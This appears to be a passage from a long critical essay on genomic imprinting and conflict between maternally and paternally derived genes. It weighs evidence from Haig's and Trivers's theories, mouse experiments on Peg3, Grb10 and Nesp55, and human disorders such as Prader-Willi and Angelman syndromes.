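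Trivers describes the idea as a way for the two sets of genes to compromise and reduce wasteful conflict, but calls it "only a theoretical possibility". It would also be hard to recognise, because the threshold of 4*C* is the same as the one for uninformed genes, which do best when Bob helps both half-siblings. Selection on the majority of his genes could therefore make him help both without any trade.

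### Can one part of the body mislead another?

Signals between animals tend to take little energy and be reliable when sender and receiver have the same interests. If their interests differ, selection can favour misleading signals, and then favour receivers that respond less to them. In the 2002 talk, Haig used this idea to explain the hormones of pregnancy. The fetus releases about a gram of human placental lactogen into the mother's blood each day, yet the hormone has relatively little effect on her. Haig compared such hormones to junk mail, which is cheap to send and occasionally works. He said communication within a single body was different because the sender and receiver were not in conflict.

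That contrast is hard to reconcile with his own theory. *Igf2* makes a growth signal inside the fetus, and Trivers reports that the receptor made by *Igf2r* destroys about 70 per cent of it. Trivers regards such waste as a hallmark of conflict, since an organism whose genes all shared the same interests could make less of the signal.

In a 2008 commentary, *Kinship asymmetries and the divided self*, Haig acknowledged that signals between parts of one body might be manipulative too. Suppose a paternally expressed gene in an infant strengthens the hunger signals to the brain, so that the infant demands more milk than it needs for food. Selection could then favour a maternally expressed gene that makes the brain less sensitive to those signals. After many rounds of this, hunger signals might be very strong yet have only a modest effect.

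This gives a clearer meaning to Trivers's idea that the two selves might deceive each other. One part of the body sends an exaggerated signal, and another evolves to discount it. This doesn't require two selves, or that either gene intend anything. But researchers would still have to find such a pair of genes in the brain, because a strong signal with a weak effect can have other causes.

### Haig's calculation about incest

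Haig's most striking example of how genes' interests can differ is incest between a father and his daughter. He discussed it in a 1999 paper, *Asymmetric relations: internal conflicts and the horror of incest*, and again in the Darwin College lecture.

The lecture used a simple model in which the daughter has a child by her father and so has one fewer child with an unrelated man. The father has no fewer children with other women as a result. The inbred child is less likely to survive and reproduce, so its fitness is a fraction *w* of the other child's. Counting the expected copies of each gene gives the results that Azara Blog reports.

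If the daughter's parents are unrelated, a gene she inherited from her mother is absent from her father. It has a one-in-two chance of reaching a child by either man, so it loses if *w* is below 1. A gene she inherited from her father is also in him. Each of them passes it on with a probability of ½, so the inbred child carries one copy on average. The gene gains if 1 × *w* is more than ½.

| Gene | Expected copies in the daughter's child by an unrelated man | Expected copies in her child by her father | Gene gains if *w* is above |
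|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter's, maternally derived | ½ | ½ | never gains |
| Daughter's, paternally derived | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Daughter's, uninformed | ½ | ¾ | ⅔ |
| Father's | ¼ | ¾ | ⅓ |

The daughter's two sets of genes therefore have opposite interests whenever *w* is between ½ and 1. When *w* is between ⅓ and ½, her father's genes gain and both sets of her genes lose. The calculation counts only copies of genes, not any injury to the daughter, and a gain for some of her genes would not benefit her.

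Haig suggested that this asymmetry might be one reason incest causes so much psychological trauma. Trivers similarly suggests that a child whose father forces her into incest may feel some ambivalence, because the genes she inherited from him may act to hide what he did. The writer at Azara Blog thought Haig's suggestion went a step beyond the existing evidence.

That criticism is fair, and it also applies to Trivers's suggestion. Coercion by a parent is enough to explain trauma, and a child may keep silent because she fears her father or depends on him. A more informative test would compare victims of fathers with victims of stepfathers. A stepfather is normally unrelated to both sets of the child's genes, so the model predicts no conflict between the two sets. But a difference between the two groups of victims could also reflect how long the child had known the man and how much she trusted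 him.

### The self in *From Darwin to Derrida*

Haig's book *From Darwin to Derrida* (2020) includes a chapter called "Intrapersonal Conflict", the same title as his 2006 essay. According to the review in *American Scientist*, chapters 2 to 11 are modified versions of essays he published over 20 years.

Dawkins described organisms as robots built by their genes. Haig thinks this is misleading because the parts of a machine work together for a shared purpose, whereas the parts of an organism can conflict. He includes conflicts that go beyond genetics, such as the one between a person's decision not to have children and the evolved tendencies that favour having them. He also says that moral experience often involves negotiating between several inner voices.

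Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, explains that "social selves" in the book's subtitle refers to the idea that an organism is a collective whose genes have different interests. He praises Haig's work on genetic conflict and says biologists will almost inevitably treat organisms this way. He reads Haig as holding that conflict within the genome is analogous to psychological conflict and threatens the idea of an organism as an autonomous agent.

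An analogy of this kind would hold even if genetic conflict had no effect on the mind, just as two companies can have similar quarrels without one causing the other. To explain why people find choices hard, Haig needs the stronger claim that genes with different interests have shaped the parts of the brain involved in choosing.

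## What do experiments on mice show about imprinted genes and behaviour?

Mice are good for testing whether genetic conflict has shaped the brain, because researchers can disable the copy of a gene that came from one parent and leave the other copy intact. If the mouse then behaves differently, the gene affects behaviour. The change is evidence of conflict only if it goes in the direction that a theory of conflict predicts, and it is stronger evidence if someone made the prediction before seeing the result.

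### Mice with extra cells from one parent

According to *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases*, mouse embryos with only maternal chromosomes die because they lack a father's marks at just two places in the genome, one of which controls *Igf2*. But cells from these embryos, or from embryos with only paternal chromosomes, can survive if researchers mix them with cells from a normal embryo. The mixture grows into a chimera, a single animal with cells from both embryos.

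Spurrett describes how Barry Keverne and colleagues (1996) used chimeras to study the brain. Each mouse had either all-maternal or all-paternal cells alongside normal ones. The team used markers in the added cells to trace where those cells ended up.

Mice with more all-maternal cells had smaller bodies and larger brains than ordinary mice, while those with more all-paternal cells had larger bodies and smaller brains. The added all-maternal cells contributed heavily to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, especially at the front, and to the striatum and hippocampus beneath it. Few of them were in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and sexual behaviour. All-paternal cells were common in the hypothalamus but not in the cortex.

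The kinship theory predicted the difference in body size but not the differences in the brain. To predict those, someone would have to explain why a larger cortex or a smaller hypothalamus helps a mouse's maternal kin more than its paternal kin. Burt and Trivers called the meaning of the brain result "mostly obscure", and Haig thought it could support only "wild speculations", so it is weak evidence that maternal genes promote reason and paternal genes promote passion.

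The method also changes every imprinted gene at once. An all-paternal cell has a double dose of the genes that are active only when inherited from the father, and no product from those active only when inherited from the mother. Such cells might be rare in the cortex because they need one of the missing products to survive there. The chimeras show that imprinted genes matter for brain development, but not which behaviours either set would favour.

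A newer technique gives individual cells in an otherwise normal mouse two copies of one chromosome from the same parent. *Phenotypic analysis with trans-recombination–based genetic mosaic models* reviews its use in the cortex. Astrocytes, which support the nerve cells, multiplied more with two paternal copies of chromosome 7 than with two maternal ones, so paternally derived genes can promote growth even in the region where all-paternal cells were scarce. The review also describes work on *Cdkn1c*, a growth inhibitor that helped the individual cells in which it was active to grow and survive. We therefore can't infer an imprinted gene's effect in the brain from its effect on body size.

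### The search for imprinted genes in the brain

To find imprinted genes, researchers cross two strains of mice whose DNA differs at many known points. They sequence RNA from the offspring and count how much came from each strain's copy of a gene. If one copy is more active, the cause could be the strain it came from rather than the parent, so they repeat the cross with the parents' strains swapped. A gene is imprinted if the mother's copy is more active in both crosses, or if the father's copy is.

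In *Transcriptome-Wide Identification of Novel Imprinted Genes in Neonatal Mouse Brain*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2008) used this method on newborn mice and found 26 candidate imprinted genes. A second method confirmed 17 of them, but only three of those were new.

Two years later, Christopher Gregg and colleagues reported over 1,300 imprinted loci in the mouse brain, about ten times the number then known. They examined the brains of 15-day embryos and two regions of the adult brain, the medial prefrontal cortex and the preoptic area, which adjoins the hypothalamus. Catherine Dulac, whose laboratory did the work, cited Keverne's chimeras when she explained the choice of regions in an interview, *Vive La Différence*. She also said that the imprinted genes already known were most active in areas involved in pain, eating and social behaviour.

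If the new figure had been right, conflict between maternally and paternally derived genes could have affected far more of what the brain does. DeVeale, van der Kooy and Babak (2012), in *Critical Evaluation of Imprinted Gene Expression by RNA–Seq*, tested the figure by repeating the embryo survey with the same two strains and the same criteria, but with embryos about two and a half days older. They found 32 of the 42 previously known imprinted genes that the first survey had detected, but only 51 of the 396 new ones, when chance alone would have produced about 24.

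The main problem was that Gregg's team had treated every piece of RNA they sequenced as an independent observation. Suppose 65 of 100 pieces match the mother's copy of a gene. If the pieces are independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. But the laboratory copies the material before sequencing it. If the 100 pieces came from just 20 original molecules, divided 13 to 7, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four.

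DeVeale and colleagues measured the noise by comparing two mice from the same type of cross as if they had come from opposite crosses. Imprinting can't produce a positive result in this comparison, yet it yielded nearly as many "imprinted" genes as the real one. It also yielded about as many genes that seemed to be imprinted in only one sex, a category to which Gregg's team had assigned 347 genes. The researchers then checked 17 of the new loci, chosen at random, with a different sequencing method and confirmed none. All 17 were in genes where measurements at different points had conflicted, but that was true of about 95 per cent of the new genes.

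With a stricter analysis, DeVeale and colleagues tested 11 new candidate imprinted genes of their own and confirmed six, four of them close to genes already known to be imprinted. They estimated that the mouse has about 175 imprinted genes in total, but warned that the figure was uncertain and accepted that more could exist in tissues or at ages nobody had examined.

Later surveys shifted attention to genes with both copies active but one parent's copy slightly more active than the other's. *Quantitative and functional interrogation of parent-of-origin allelic expression biases in the brain*, a 2015 study, reports that a substantial number of imprinted genes show this bias in at least some tissues. This could still fit Haig's "loudest voice" result, in which one copy falls completely silent, because a tissue sample mixes many types of cell. A gene that is imprinted in only some of them will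 look slightly biased overall. The single-cell work on the cortex supports this explanation, because it found that the activity of imprinted genes depends on the type of cell.

*Reassessment of weak parent-of-origin expression bias* (2023) reanalysed four large mouse surveys, covering the whole brain, the cerebellum and several smaller regions, and concluded that weak biases towards one parent's copy of a gene rarely exist outside the parts of the genome already known to be imprinted. This supports the earlier estimate that at most a few hundred genes are imprinted. Conflict could still be important in the brain, since one gene can have a large effect, but a long list of imprinted genes can't establish that it is. Disabling genes one at a time provides better evidence.

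### *Peg3* and the care of pups

Only the father's copy of *Peg3* ("paternally expressed gene 3") is active. In 1999, Li and colleagues reported that mother mice without a working paternal copy were worse at building nests and retrieving stray pups, released less milk, and had fewer pups survive. They also had fewer brain cells that make oxytocin, a hormone involved in both maternal care and the release of milk. Normal pups raised by these mothers grew slowly until weaning and then caught up.

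The result became a standard example of an imprinted gene that affects behaviour, but the kinship theory doesn't obviously predict it. The genes a mother inherited from each of her parents are equally related to her pups, so selection should favour the same level of maternal care for both sets of genes. Both *Genomic imprinting and its effects on postnatal growth and adult metabolism* and *Developmental Programming Mediated by Complementary Roles of Imprinted Grb10 in Mother and Pup* describe maternal care as a poor fit for the theory.

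Trivers's example of a mouse whose maternally and paternally inherited genes disagree about helping her sisters' pups could reconcile the prediction with the *Peg3* results, but the experiments didn't test it. They measured how well a female looked after one set of pups, not how she divided her care between her own pups and her sisters'. Coadaptation is at least as good an explanation. Other researchers found that pups without the paternal copy of *Peg3* suckled poorly, so the same gene seemed to help the mother to feed her pups and the pups to eat.

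It is now uncertain whether *Peg3* affects maternal care at all. In *A Novel Mutant Allele of Pw1/Peg3 Does Not Affect Maternal Behavior*, Denizot, Besson and colleagues (2016) describe a new mutation they made, which removed over 90 per cent of the gene's protein-coding sequence. They compared normal females with females lacking the mother's copy, the father's copy or both, using at least 12 of each. They tested virgin females with three foster pups for 20 minutes, and new mothers with their own litters for seven minutes. Observers who didn't know which mice carried the mutation timed how long each female took to retrieve the pups and build a nest, and how long she crouched over the pups.

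The four groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Their oxytocin levels and numbers of oxytocin cells were also similar, and pups without the paternal copy drank as much milk as normal ones. But mice without the paternal copy grew less, and were 15 to 20 per cent lighter by two months of age.

Denizot and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in how each team disabled the gene. Li's team inserted a piece of DNA that included a gene for resistance to the drug neomycin, and such insertions can disrupt neighbouring genes. In an early version of the mice that Denizot's team made, a neomycin resistance gene silenced *Peg3* until the team removed it. The two teams also tested their mice at different times of day and at first used different strains, though Li's team later found the same poor mothering in the strain that Denizot's team used.

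Faulty methods may not be the whole explanation, because a third group did find defects. Frey and Kim (2015), in *Tissue-Specific Contributions of Paternally Expressed Gene 3 in Lactation and Maternal Care*, disabled *Peg3* in particular tissues. Females released milk poorly if they lacked the gene in the mammary gland, but not if they lacked it in the hypothalamus. Some of the mutant females also had trouble building nests. If the milk problem begins in the mammary gland, slow growth in a mutant mother's pups doesn't show that she behaves differently towards them.

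Natural variation doesn't settle the question either. *Hypothalamic expression of Peg3 gene is associated with maternal care differences* compared two mouse strains with different versions of *Peg3*. Among the descendants of a cross between them, females with one copy of each version were worse mothers on average than females with two copies of the same version. If *Peg3* is responsible and only the father's copy works, half of the mixed females should have one version active and half the other, so on average they should do about as well as the rest. Another gene nearby may be involved.

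The effect on growth is much better established than the effect on behaviour. It has appeared in every *Peg3* mutant, and the kinship theory predicts paternally expressed genes that make young animals grow. The effect on behaviour is disputed, and the theory didn't predict it. Even if the effect is real, a mouse that is slow to fetch her pups has a weaker tendency to fetch them, and nothing in these tests suggests that she is conflicted about doing so.

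### *Grb10* and social dominance

*Grb10* is unusual because most of the body uses the mother's copy while nerve cells in the brain use the father's. Researchers can therefore disable only the father's copy to study what the gene does in the brain, with little effect on the rest of the animal.

In 2011, Garfield and colleagues linked the gene to dominance using the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and the one that backs out loses. Males without the paternal copy were less likely to back out. Their cages also contained more mice with trimmed whiskers, and the trimming is usually done by a dominant cage-mate.

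But those males had lived alone for a long time before the tube test, and isolation alters behaviour related to dominance. Rienecker, Chavasse and colleagues (2019), in *Detailed analysis of paternal knockout Grb10 mice suggests effects on stability*, repeated the work with mice that lived in groups of four, two normal and two mutant. They tested both sexes at two, six and ten months of age. In 128 matches between strangers and 273 between cage-mates, the mutants did not win significantly more or less than half at any age or in either sex. The mutants were also no more likely than the normal mice to trim whiskers.

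The team then kept another set of mice alone for 30 days, as in the original study. This time the mutant males won only 22 per cent of 27 matches, the opposite of the earlier result, while mutant females won 72 per cent of 39. The matches weren't independent, though, because each mouse fought on three successive days, and on the first day alone neither sex's win rate differed significantly from an even split. Rienecker and colleagues suggest that the gene affects how stable social behaviour is, because a mouse's rank on one test of dominance didn't reliably match its rank on another. But they had no separate cages of normal mice for comparison.

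The kinship theory would have predicted that mice lacking a paternally expressed gene give way more easily. In many mammals, young males leave home and females stay, so an animal's neighbours tend to be more closely related to it through its mother. Fewer copies of its paternally derived genes are then lost when a neighbour does badly, so selection should favour paternally expressed genes that make their carrier more competitive. Garfield's mutant males did the reverse of what the theory predicts. In Rienecker's study, the isolated males fit the prediction but the females contradicted it. The prediction would reverse with a different pattern of movement, so almost any result could be made to fit the theory afterwards.

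### Waiting for a larger reward

Dent, Humby and colleagues (2018) make the most direct claim to have found genetic conflict in behaviour, in *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10 Suggests Intragenomic Conflict*. They compared *Grb10* with *Nesp55*, a product of the *Nesp* gene, which is active only in the copy from the mother. Both are active in many of the same brain cells, including some in the hypothalamus and two areas of the brainstem. The team had already found that mice without maternal *Nesp55* tended to choose a small reward now over a larger one later. They then gave the same test to mice without paternal *Grb10*.

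About 23 male mice took part. A mouse poked its nose into one hole for a small drink of diluted condensed milk, or into another for a drink twice as large. The small drink always came after one second. The large one came after one second in the first block of trials, eight in the second and 16 in the third. Before it could choose freely in each block, the mouse had to try both holes so it could learn the current delay.

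All the mice chose the large drink less often as the delay grew, but mice without paternal *Grb10* chose it more often than normal mice did. These mice did as well as normal mice on a separate test of stopping an action they had already begun. Dent and colleagues concluded that the two genes have opposite effects on one specific kind of impulsiveness, and called this the first direct evidence that intragenomic conflict affects adult behaviour.

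Two findings support their reading. Neither mutation affects growth in the womb or before weaning, so the behaviour is unlikely to be a side effect of the better-known conflict over food from the mother. The difference between the groups also disappeared in control sessions where both drinks always came after one second, which suggests that it was related to the delay.

But the gap between the mutants and normal mice didn't widen significantly as the delay increased, because the groups already differed in the first block, when there was no extra delay. If the mutants were simply more patient, the gap should have widened. Dent and colleagues suggest that normal mice may have come to dislike the hole associated with waiting, and they don't rule out a difference in how the mice perceived the rewards.

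The opposite effects of the two genes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If one maternally expressed gene and one paternally expressed gene each affected impulsiveness in a random direction, they would oppose each other half the time. The case for conflict over growth rests on many genes and on a prediction about which parent's genes should promote growth. The impulsiveness evidence comes from only two genes, and the theory had suggested that they might have opposite effects without specifying which should make mice more willing to wait. It is hard to see how it could have, since the mouse drank the milk itself and no maternal or paternal relative gained or lost.

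### Food beside the smell of a fox

The following year, Jon Wilkins (one of Dent's co-authors) and Tanmoy Bhattacharya published a model that predicts which parent's genes will favour risk. It concerns bet-hedging, in which selection favours an allele that lowers the average number of offspring because it also makes that number less variable. In most mammals, males vary more than females in how many offspring they have. The model therefore predicts that paternally derived genes will favour caution and maternally derived genes will favour risk.

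Wilkins and Bhattacharya cited the milk experiments as support. In the wild, a mouse that waits for food may lose it to a rival or meet a predator, so choosing the delayed drink could be the riskier choice. This explained the result after the fact, and it reinterpreted behaviour first described as less impulsive as more reckless. But it also implied that mice without paternal *Grb10* should take more risks in other situations, which researchers could test.

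Dent, Rienecker and colleagues (2020), in *Mice lacking paternal expression of imprinted Grb10 are risk‐takers*, trained 24 male mice to cross a chamber to reach food, then added a chemical that smells of fox to the chamber floor. Mice without paternal *Grb10* set off on average 85 seconds sooner than normal mice. The smell delayed all but one of the normal mice and only half of the mutants. After exposure to the smell, both groups startled more at a loud noise, by similar amounts. Other mice with the same mutation worked no harder than normal mice for a milk reward. The mutants therefore seemed more willing to accept the danger for the food, rather than less frightened or hungrier.

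This is the best result for conflict over behaviour in mice, because the prediction came before the result. But it comes from one experiment on only 24 mice, and the paper gives inconsistent group sizes, with 11 normal and 13 mutant mice in its methods but 14 and 10 in its results. A second prediction failed. Mice without maternal *Nesp55* are less willing to explore unfamiliar places, so the mutants in this study should have been more willing. They explored no more than normal mice, though the paper suggests that the tests may have been too insensitive to detect an increase.

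The successful prediction also came from the bet-hedging model, not the kinship theory. That model depends on how much reproductive success varies in each sex, whereas the kinship theory depends on relatedness. Dent and colleagues note that nobody has formally modelled risk-taking under the kinship theory. They suggest that if a mouse's rivals are mostly its mother's relatives, its maternally derived genes lose less when a rival takes the food, so those genes should favour more risk-taking. Both theories would then predict the same result in mice. Comparing species could separate them, because the kinship prediction should change with which sex leaves home, while the bet-hedging prediction should hold in nearly all mammals.

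In both papers, Dent and colleagues connect their findings to what Haig called the "parliament of the mind", and suggest that opposing parental genes may help to explain choices that look irrational. Their experiments weren't designed to test for such choices. In the milk test, they analysed each animal's choices only after its performance had been stable for several sessions. If opposition between the two genes made choices harder to settle, disabling one of them might have helped the mice settle sooner. The mutants took about 48 sessions and the normal mice about 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test used so few animals that it could have missed a small effect, but it did show that the mutants steadily preferred the larger drink more than the normal mice did.

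## What do human disorders show about maternal and paternal genes in the mind?

Two rare disorders, Prader-Willi syndrome and Angelman syndrome, come close to an experiment researchers can't do on people, which is to disable a gene and see how behaviour changes. Both result from the loss of imprinted genes in the same region of chromosome 15. Children with Prader-Willi syndrome lack the products of several genes that work only when they come from the father, while children with Angelman syndrome lack the product of a gene that, in nerve cells, works only when it comes from the mother.

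### Opposite losses in one region

Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes can both result from a deletion, the loss of a piece of one chromosome, in the same region of chromosome 15. If the chromosome inherited from the father lacks this region, the child has Prader-Willi syndrome because the mother's copies of several genes there are silent. If the chromosome inherited from the mother lacks it, the father's copies of those genes still work, but his copy of another gene, *UBE3A*, is silent in nerve cells, so the child has Angelman syndrome.

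According to *Puzzle Pieces*, a review of the brain in Prader-Willi syndrome, deletions cause about 70 per cent of cases. In about 25 per cent, the child inherits both copies of chromosome 15 from the mother and none from the father. In most of the rest, the father's chromosome is there but has the wrong imprinting marks.

The syndromes aren't exact mirror images, because each involves the loss of different genes. Neither shows what happens when only one parent's genes influence the brain. A child with the deletion on the chromosome inherited from the father still has the father's copies of nearly all other genes, including most of the imprinted ones.

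A disorder of this kind shows what the missing gene normally does, but not that healthy people experience a struggle between their genes. As with the growth genes, the effect depends on which parent the gene came from, which is a reason to suspect conflict over which alleles spread. But a baby with both sets of genes could still feed and sleep without any inner struggle.

### Feeding, crying and smiling

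Under the kinship theory, Kotler and Haig (2018) write in *The tempo of human childhood*, genes that are active when inherited from the mother should make a child less demanding of her and her relatives, or more demanding of the father and his. Genes that are active when inherited from the father should do the opposite. A baby with Prader-Willi syndrome should therefore demand little of its mother, and a baby with Angelman syndrome should demand a lot.

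Much of the behaviour of these babies fits the theory. Haig (2014) reports in *Troubled sleep* that babies with Prader-Willi syndrome suckle and cry weakly and sleep a lot, while those with Angelman syndrome wake often at night. The table lists other features that doctors and researchers have described.

| Behaviour | Prader-Willi syndrome | Angelman syndrome | Fit with the kinship theory |
|---|---|---|---|
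| Feeding | Weak suckling, then overeating from about age three | Trouble eating | Good only for the weak suckling |
| Crying and expression | Weak cry, flat expression | Frequent smiles and laughter | Good |
| Sleep in infancy | A lot of sleep | Frequent waking | Good |
| Later social behaviour | Tantrums, anxiety, social difficulties | Eager for company, but no speech | Unclear |

Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome also have very poor muscle tone, which could explain the weak suckling and the weak cry. This weakens the case that the missing genes affect what a baby wants. It isn't a serious problem for the kinship theory, because a baby that can't suckle hard takes less from its mother whatever the reason.

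The smiling in Angelman syndrome is harder to explain by muscle tone. In his response to commentaries, Haig cites evidence that these children's smiles attract more attention from adults than the smiles of children with other intellectual disabilities, and that they smile less as they get older. Both findings fit the idea that paternally expressed genes promote smiling because it brings care when a child most needs it. Haig also suggests that the absence of speech fits the theory, since a child who talks early might be less demanding. This argument is much less convincing, because a severe disorder of brain development could prevent speech for many reasons.

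### Do babies wake at night to delay a sibling?

Haig's main argument in *Troubled sleep* is about waking at night. Frequent suckling, especially at night, delays the return of a mother's fertility. Blurton Jones and da Costa had proposed that babies evolved to wake and suckle because this delays the birth of a sibling who would compete with them for care. The benefit could be large. In rural Senegal, 16 per cent of children died in their second year if their mother gave birth again during that year, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. But longer gaps between births leave the mother with fewer children in total.

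Suppose a delay brings the baby a benefit *B* and costs the mother's other offspring *C*. Selection on the mother's genes favours the delay only if *B* is greater than *C*. The baby's own maternally and paternally derived genes have different interests in the delay when

*r*ₚ < *B*/*C* < *r*ₘ

Here *r*ₘ and *r*ₚ are the relatedness of the baby's maternally and paternally derived genes to the mother's other offspring. As in pregnancy, *r*ₘ is ½ and *r*ₚ is lower on average. If *r*ₚ is ¼ and the benefit is 0.4 times the cost, selection on the paternally derived genes favours waking the mother, while selection on the maternally derived genes favours letting her sleep.

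Haig points out that babies' sleep becomes more broken after six months, about when waking could most delay the next pregnancy, and then gradually settles. Breastfed babies wake more than bottle-fed ones, including among babies in Thailand who sleep with their parents. Breastfed babies also sleep longer if their mothers don't nurse them at night, although they drink the same milk, which counts against the common explanation that bottle-fed babies wake less because formula is slower to digest.

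These findings concern the different interests of mother and baby. The two syndromes provide the evidence that a baby's maternal and paternal genes affect sleep in opposite ways.

McKenna (2014), an anthropologist who has filmed hundreds of these awakenings, objected in *Night waking among breastfeeding mothers and infants* that babies wake for many reasons. In his data, the mother had stirred about two seconds before the baby in 40 per cent of cases, and some of these awakenings led to feeds that might not have happened otherwise. Waking can also end a dangerous pause in breathing. Some breastfed babies wake twice a night to feed and others 13 to 15 times, and feeds can fall by 50 to 70 per cent if the baby sleeps about ten feet from the mother.

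These observations show that delaying a sibling can't be the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out as one reason waking evolved. Haig replied that selection acts on the total effect of waking, including its benefits for nutrition. McKenna accepted that both of them might be partly right.

McKenna also doubted that Western parents' complaints reflect anything universal because, he argued, their culture teaches them to expect trouble. Haig responded with a survey that included five Western countries and the five Asian countries McKenna had mentioned. In every country, some parents reported sleep problems, and the Western countries didn't stand out.

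A separate disagreement shows how hard the idea is to test. Hinde (2014), in *Essential tensions in infant rearing*, agreed that mothers and infants have divergent interests but cautioned against treating night nursing as a way to delay the next birth. As Haig describes her argument, baby marmosets wake their mothers most around the time the mothers ovulate again, so nursing evidently doesn't prevent ovulation. Haig answered that babies should wake most when their mothers are becoming fertile, because that is when waking could delay the next birth. He conceded that the observation fits either conflict or harmony between mother and infant.

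McKenna's most important question was whether we can infer a gene's normal function from children with severe disorders, whose symptoms vary greatly. The sleep of children with Angelman syndrome also depends partly on how their parents respond. In small studies, the children slept much better when parents stopped responding to night waking. This would fit if the waking serves to get a response, but ordinary learning could also explain it.

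More detailed sleep measurements have given mixed results. McNamara (2014), in *Comment on David Haig's 'Troubled sleep'*, argued that the hypothesis has consequences for the structure of sleep. According to Haig's reply, McNamara proposed that paternally expressed genes promote rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and maternally expressed genes promote the other stages. As this proposal predicts, mice without a working maternal copy of *Ube3a* have less slow-wave sleep, one of the other stages. But older children with Angelman syndrome spend a smaller proportion of their sleep in REM, while the proposal predicts a larger one. When Haig wrote, nobody had studied the structure of sleep in babies with the syndrome.

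Haig suggested that competing genetic influences might make falling asleep and staying asleep disorderly in healthy babies. Such disorder would be closer to conflict within a person than a simple difference in how much a baby sleeps. But the syndromes can't test this idea, because each removes one of the supposedly competing influences. If the two sets of genes disrupt sleep by opposing each other, we might expect babies who lack one side's contribution to sleep more smoothly. Babies with Angelman syndrome clearly don't, although their disorder could disrupt sleep in other ways.

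A later study, *Postpartum depression and mother–offspring conflict over maternal investment*, found more depressive symptoms at six months in mothers whose babies woke more often. This fits the idea that babies' waking burdens mothers, but the study didn't examine imprinted genes.

### From weak suckling to overeating

The kinship theory has the most trouble explaining why the weak appetite in Prader-Willi syndrome doesn't last. The theory predicts that a child without the father's contribution will be less demanding, but these children come to want more food than other children do. *Face processing and exploration of social signals in Prader-Willi syndrome* describes a switch at around the age of three, when they begin to gain too much weight and then to overeat because they don't feel full. Without limits on their food, many become dangerously obese.

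Kotler and Haig's account of human childhood offers a possible explanation. Other great apes nurse their young until the young can largely feed themselves. In societies without modern contraception, human mothers typically wean their children at two or three, several years before the children can manage an adult diet. Until then, the children depend on specially prepared food, which people other than the mother often help provide. A strong appetite for this food might benefit the mother because it would let her stop nursing and have another baby sooner. On this view, the same maternally derived genes could favour weak suckling in a baby and eager eating in a three-year-old.

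The timing fits well, since the overeating begins at about the age when children would have stopped nursing. But the explanation fails if the mother provides most of the extra food, because a child who never feels full is then a burden on her.

The answer may depend on how much fathers provide. Úbeda (2008), in *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care*, extended the kinship theory to species in which both parents care for their young. He found that selection can favour the opposite pattern of imprinting in the same gene when the parents' relative contributions change, even if the father never contributes more than the mother. Selection on maternally derived genes favours taking more from the father, so the change in Prader-Willi syndrome might be explained if fathers and their relatives contributed more once nursing ended.

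The theory is flexible enough to explain a weak appetite, a strong one, or a switch between them, so to test it, researchers would need independent evidence of who fed young children during human evolution. There is also a simpler explanation for the overeating. The syndrome disrupts the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, so these children's appetite may result from that damage rather than serve the mother's interests.

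Puberty poses a similar problem for the theory. Kotler and Haig argue that paternally expressed genes slow a child's progress towards independence, so children who lack them should mature faster. They cite effects of imprinted genes on adrenarche, a rise in hormones from the adrenal glands that usually becomes clear between the ages of five and eight. But people with Prader-Willi syndrome often have too little sex hormone and don't develop fully at puberty. Kotler and Haig treat adrenarche and puberty as separate processes, since either can occur without the other. This removes the contradiction, but the theory still doesn't obviously predict incomplete puberty.

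### Are autism and psychosis opposites?

In 2008 the biologist Bernard Crespi and the sociologist Christopher Badcock made the much broader claim that autism and psychosis are opposite results of an imbalance in the effects of imprinted genes. *Asperger Traits as a Conditionally Adaptive Neurocognitive Phenotype* (2026) explains that, in their view, autism would reflect a bias towards paternal gene expression and psychosis one towards maternal gene expression. Psychosis here includes schizophrenia and related conditions, in which people may lose touch with reality.

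The hypothesis treats autism and psychosis as extremes of social thinking. *Comparative psychopharmacology of autism and psychotic-affective disorders suggests new targets for treatment* explains that, under this hypothesis, the parts of the brain involved in social life are underdeveloped in autism and some non-social abilities are overdeveloped. In psychosis, social thinking would be overdeveloped, so a person might see intentions and meanings that aren't there.

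Even if this is right, it concerns differences between people. Someone's position on a scale from autistic to psychotic could reflect the balance between two sets of genes without that person being in conflict with themselves, just as a mouse's size can reflect the balance between *Igf2* and *Igf2r*.

Paternally expressed genes tend to promote growth, so the hypothesis predicts that large babies are more likely to develop autism and small babies are more likely to develop schizophrenia. It also predicts more autism in Angelman syndrome and more psychosis in Prader-Willi syndrome. More generally, genetic changes that raise the risk of one condition should tend to lower the risk of the other.

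### Birth size as a test

Sean Byars and colleagues tested the prediction about birth size with Danish health records from 1978 to 2009, which covered more than 1.75 million births (*Birth size correlates with relative risk of neuropsychiatric disorders*, Royal Society, 2014). Longer and heavier babies had a higher risk of autism and a lower risk of schizophrenia, and the pattern reversed for shorter and lighter babies. The result held within the ordinary range of birth sizes, for example among babies weighing between about 3.7 and 4.1 kilograms.

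The effects were small. In Asian Scientist's *Size At Birth Affects Risk Of Mental Health Conditions*, Byars says the average Danish baby is 52 centimetres long and a length of 54 centimetres raises the risk of autism by 20 per cent. If 10 in every 1,000 babies of average length were later diagnosed with autism, 12 in every 1,000 of the longer babies would be. A researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the findings were probably genuine but called the evolutionary interpretation "plausible but by no means definitive".

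That caution seems right, because birth size also depends on the mother's health, the placenta and much else, which makes it a very indirect measure of imprinted genes. Very small babies had higher risks of most mental disorders, which looks more like general harm than a specific tendency towards psychosis.

Other studies haven't consistently found the same pattern. *Evaluation of Birth Weight and Neurodevelopmental Conditions Among Monozygotic and Dizygotic Twins* found the opposite for autism in a sample of 393 people. Each extra kilogram at birth went with 37 per cent lower odds. Among identical twins, the heavier one was also less likely to be autistic, although the estimate was very imprecise. Identical twins inherit the same maternal and paternal genes, so this comparison mostly reflects conditions in the womb. It shows that other causes can link birth weight and autism in the opposite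 direction, but it doesn't refute the imprinting hypothesis.

The evidence for schizophrenia is mixed too. *The Association Between High Birth Weight and Long-Term Outcomes*, a 2021 review, reports that four of six cohort studies found an association between schizophrenia and high birth weight or being large for the length of the pregnancy. In families where a parent had psychosis, high birth weight considerably raised the child's risk, although the hypothesis predicts that it should lower the risk. But the review also cites a meta-analysis in which babies over 4 kilograms had 14 per cent lower odds of psychotic disorders.

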